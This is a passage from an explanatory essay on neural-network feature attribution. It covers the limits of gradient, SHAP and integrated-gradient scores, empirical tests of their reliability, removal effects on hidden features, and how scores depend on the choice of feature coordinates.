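The first two heads have the same score but respond in opposite ways to an increase. The first and third respond identically near 1 but have scores of opposite sign. The score gives the removal effect exactly in all three cases. It fails only as a guide to small changes, because it also depends on the head's behavior between 0 and 1.

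The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is always reliable for detecting sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. It also doesn't cover gradient times activation, which isn't complete when the head is nonlinear. These scores can instead be wrong about large changes.

The result is that having both completeness and linearity conflicts with answering questions about local behaviour. Some later papers misdescribe it. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves the two properties can't coexist, but integrated gradients has both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. In response to problems with the usual axioms, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity.

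To check whether the worst-case theorem matters for trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether attribution scores could be used to predict if increasing a feature raised the output and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of the tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. A likely reason for plain gradients' failure on images, which the theorem can't explain, is that a 10% change is often too large for a gradient taken at one point to predict its effect.

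### When the inputs are hidden features

The theorem also applies when the inputs are hidden features and the model is the head, provided the head is flexible enough. Kim's linear head is not, and its weights fully determine how a change in the features affects a logit. The head in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's classifier has 150 ReLU units, and two are enough to build any head in the table. The later layers of a large language model are even more flexible.

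The argument about unrealistic inputs also applies here, to removals as well as gradients. Suppose one filter detects "not good" and another detects "not good food". Setting the first to zero while the second stays high creates a state that perhaps no review could produce. The removal effect correctly describes the head's behavior in that state, but the head was never trained on it.

The theorem assumes that the user sees only the scores. That assumption doesn't carry over here, because a researcher who can compute a gradient through the head can also run it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this. Once the researcher has a precise question, such as what effect removing one feature has, they can answer it by running the head once more, without assuming anything about the score.

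Broader questions require more model runs. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether any change of up to 5% to ten features changes the output by more than 1%. For a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 random trials would detect such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, which is practical for a small head but not for thousands of features in a language model. Direct testing therefore works best for specific interventions.

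Direct tests also help detect manipulation. In Wang and colleagues' combined model, the stop words have large gradients but the second network's output barely depends on them, so replacing those words should show that they matter little. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible.

### The choice of features

Even exact scores depend on the coordinates used to describe the network's internal state. Take a linear head with two features, a = 2 and b = 1, and the output y = a − b = 1. The scores are 2 for a and −1 for b. The same state can also be described by the sum s = a + b = 3 and the difference d = a − b = 1. The output is then d, so the scores are 0 for s and 1 for d.

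In the first description, the two features have scores of opposite sign, while in the second, one feature has a score of 1 and the other has a score of 0. Both describe the same model, and in both, the scores add up to 1 and each score equals the effect of setting that feature to zero. The descriptions differ because setting a to zero and setting s to zero are different interventions.

When features are ranked individually, an important pattern can also drop in the ranking just because several features share it. Suppose the toy network had two identical copies of the "not good" feature, each with a value of 2, and used their average. Its output would not change for any review, but the gradient score of 4 would become two scores of 2. With eight copies, each would score 0.5, the same as "slow service".

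Removal effects behave differently when a feature splits into two copies. Removing one copy lowers the average from 2 to 1, which switches off the first ReLU and reduces the logit by 2. Removing both copies also reduces the logit by 2. Each copy therefore has the same removal effect as the original feature, so adding the two effects would count the loss twice.

The score also depends on where a feature's zero point is set. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers that give the same outputs, one for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other for the same pixels coded from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are identical, but gradient times input differs. Integrated gradients also differ if the baseline is zero in both codes, but agree if it is a black image in both. In the toy network, recording "good food" as its value minus 1, and adjusting the head's biases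 to match, would change its score from −1 to 0. Rescaling a feature doesn't change gradient times activation, because multiplying the feature by ten divides its derivative by ten.

Some ways of dividing a hidden state into features are more natural than others. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the units of a text classifier are a reasonable set of features. A transformer's residual stream, the running sum of its layers' updates, gives less reason to prefer one set of axes. A sparse autoencoder supplies its own set, but two autoencoders trained on the same layer might represent a pattern with one feature or with several, and the scores would differ even if both reconstructed the state perfectly. Adding the scores of features that represent the same pattern makes the results easier to compare, but someone has to decide which features belong together.
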